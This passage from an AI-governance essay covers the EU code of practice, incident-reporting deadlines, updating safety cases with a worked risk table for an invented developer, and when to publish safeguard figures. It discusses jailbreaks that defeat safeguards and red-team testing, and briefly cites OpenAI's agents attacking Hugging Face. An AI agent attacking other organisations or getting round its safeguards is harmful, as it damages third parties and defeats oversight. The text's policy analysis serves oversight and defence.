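The EU's code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It comes closest to the method in the earlier sections. A developer must explain in a report to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the reasoning. The code's examples include new tools, more computation per answer, new uses, serious incidents, near misses and evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate. OpenAI's promises about updates, including the exemptions from six-monthly updates, come from this code.

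The 30-day jailbreak would almost certainly qualify, because it pushed risk above the stated tolerance, but a fall from 98% to 96% probably would not. If the developer makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If the update is needed for another reason, the developer only has to act within a reasonable time, so the AI Office might not hear about a jailbreak until after it is fixed.

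After learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, the developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The code also requires developers to monitor the model after launch and, as part of this, to give enough independent evaluators free access to it. That access includes the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists, which would let outsiders estimate the risk without safeguards for themselves. No US state law described here gives testers a comparable right.

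A simple rule would fill the gap in the American laws. A developer whose own tests show that it is below its control target would have to report that within a fixed number of days, even if no harm had occurred. By itself, this rule would reward companies for setting low targets or not testing, so it would have to come with a minimum test frequency and an outside review of the target. Without such a duty, outsiders depend on what companies choose to reveal. Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did about its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also chose to let outside researchers examine information about the attack.

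### Keeping a safety case up to date

A safety case is a good place for a developer to record all of this because it already links each piece of evidence to a claim about risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope covers the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are running. Readers of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise.

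Their sketch of a case includes an expiry condition. It allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for a certain amount of further training. Once those allowances are used up, the developer must write a new case. The invented developer could add that its case also expires if the unsafeguarded risk reaches 0.5, the lower bound on effectiveness drops below the target, or jailbreaks use up the year's exposure budget.

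An update has to recalculate the whole argument, because changes that look harmless separately can break it together:

| Part of the case | At launch | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafeguarded risk per year | 0.2 | 0.3, because of better tools |
| Control target | 95% | 96.7% |
| Effectiveness (lower bound) | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Risk per year while safeguards work | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Days a year that jailbreaks defeat the safeguards | None assumed | 3.75 |
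| Total risk per year | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The risk is above the tolerance, because at these values the tolerance allows the safeguards to be broken for only about a day a year. Someone who read only the effectiveness figure would miss this, because effectiveness has barely changed and still exceeds the higher target.

Besides these numbers, the update should contain:

- every change to the model, the safeguards and the access routes since the last version
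- all test results, with the number of attempts, the grader and the tests that went badly
- each confirmed jailbreak, with its exposure time and the evidence that the patch works
- the assumptions that turned out wrong, and what the developer now assumes instead
- the reviewer's objections and the developer's answers
- the decision, who made it, and what would make the case expire next

The developer should also keep the old versions. METR published both its original review of the February report and a second that accounts for Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company first claimed.

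Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the main criticism of safety cases, that they can create false confidence when nobody can write or review one properly. There is little hard evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly think they do. False confidence seems a greater danger for updates than for first versions, since a reviewer who approved the last case will be inclined to skim the next. Reviewers should therefore repeat some of the work, for example by running 200 of the attacks themselves and grading the answers without seeing the developer's scores.

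### Whether to publish the figures

Anthropic says it shows some information only to evaluators because it could help malicious people or competitors. In November, it mainly cited competitors, saying that the redactions in METR's assessment removed information that could accelerate other developers. METR, as quoted by Brinsa, said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The concern about competitors hardly applies to safeguards, because knowing that a model's safeguards are 96% effective doesn't help a rival build a better model.

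The danger from attackers is more serious. They can use a public ranking to choose which model to try, and Timm and colleagues themselves warn that people refused by one model may turn to another. But someone who can break a model for $58 would soon have discovered its weakness without a ranking. The ranking is more useful to customers, regulators and the company's own board, who would not have found out otherwise and are the people who can get the model fixed. FAR.AI also limited what attackers could learn by holding some attacks back and giving the full transcripts only to the companies concerned.

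Whether a developer should publish a detail depends on how much it would help an attacker. If the invented developer announced that its developer interface had no classifier, attackers would move there, and the model could soon miss its target. The developer should tell a reviewer about such a weakness at once and publish it after the fix. It can publish the target, the overall result, the confidence interval, the test date and the number of days that jailbreaks were open during the previous quarter, because these would help an attacker much less. The hidden test requests, the exact blocking threshold and any jailbreak that still works should stay private.

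Publication can also discourage candour. TheZvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised Anthropic for revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. If a company loses customers with every such admission, while rivals that disclose less lose none, companies will admit less. This is a reason to require every developer to publish the same few figures on the same dates. Developers could still redact supporting evidence, provided that an outside reviewer sees it and states publicly whether anything removed would change the verdict.
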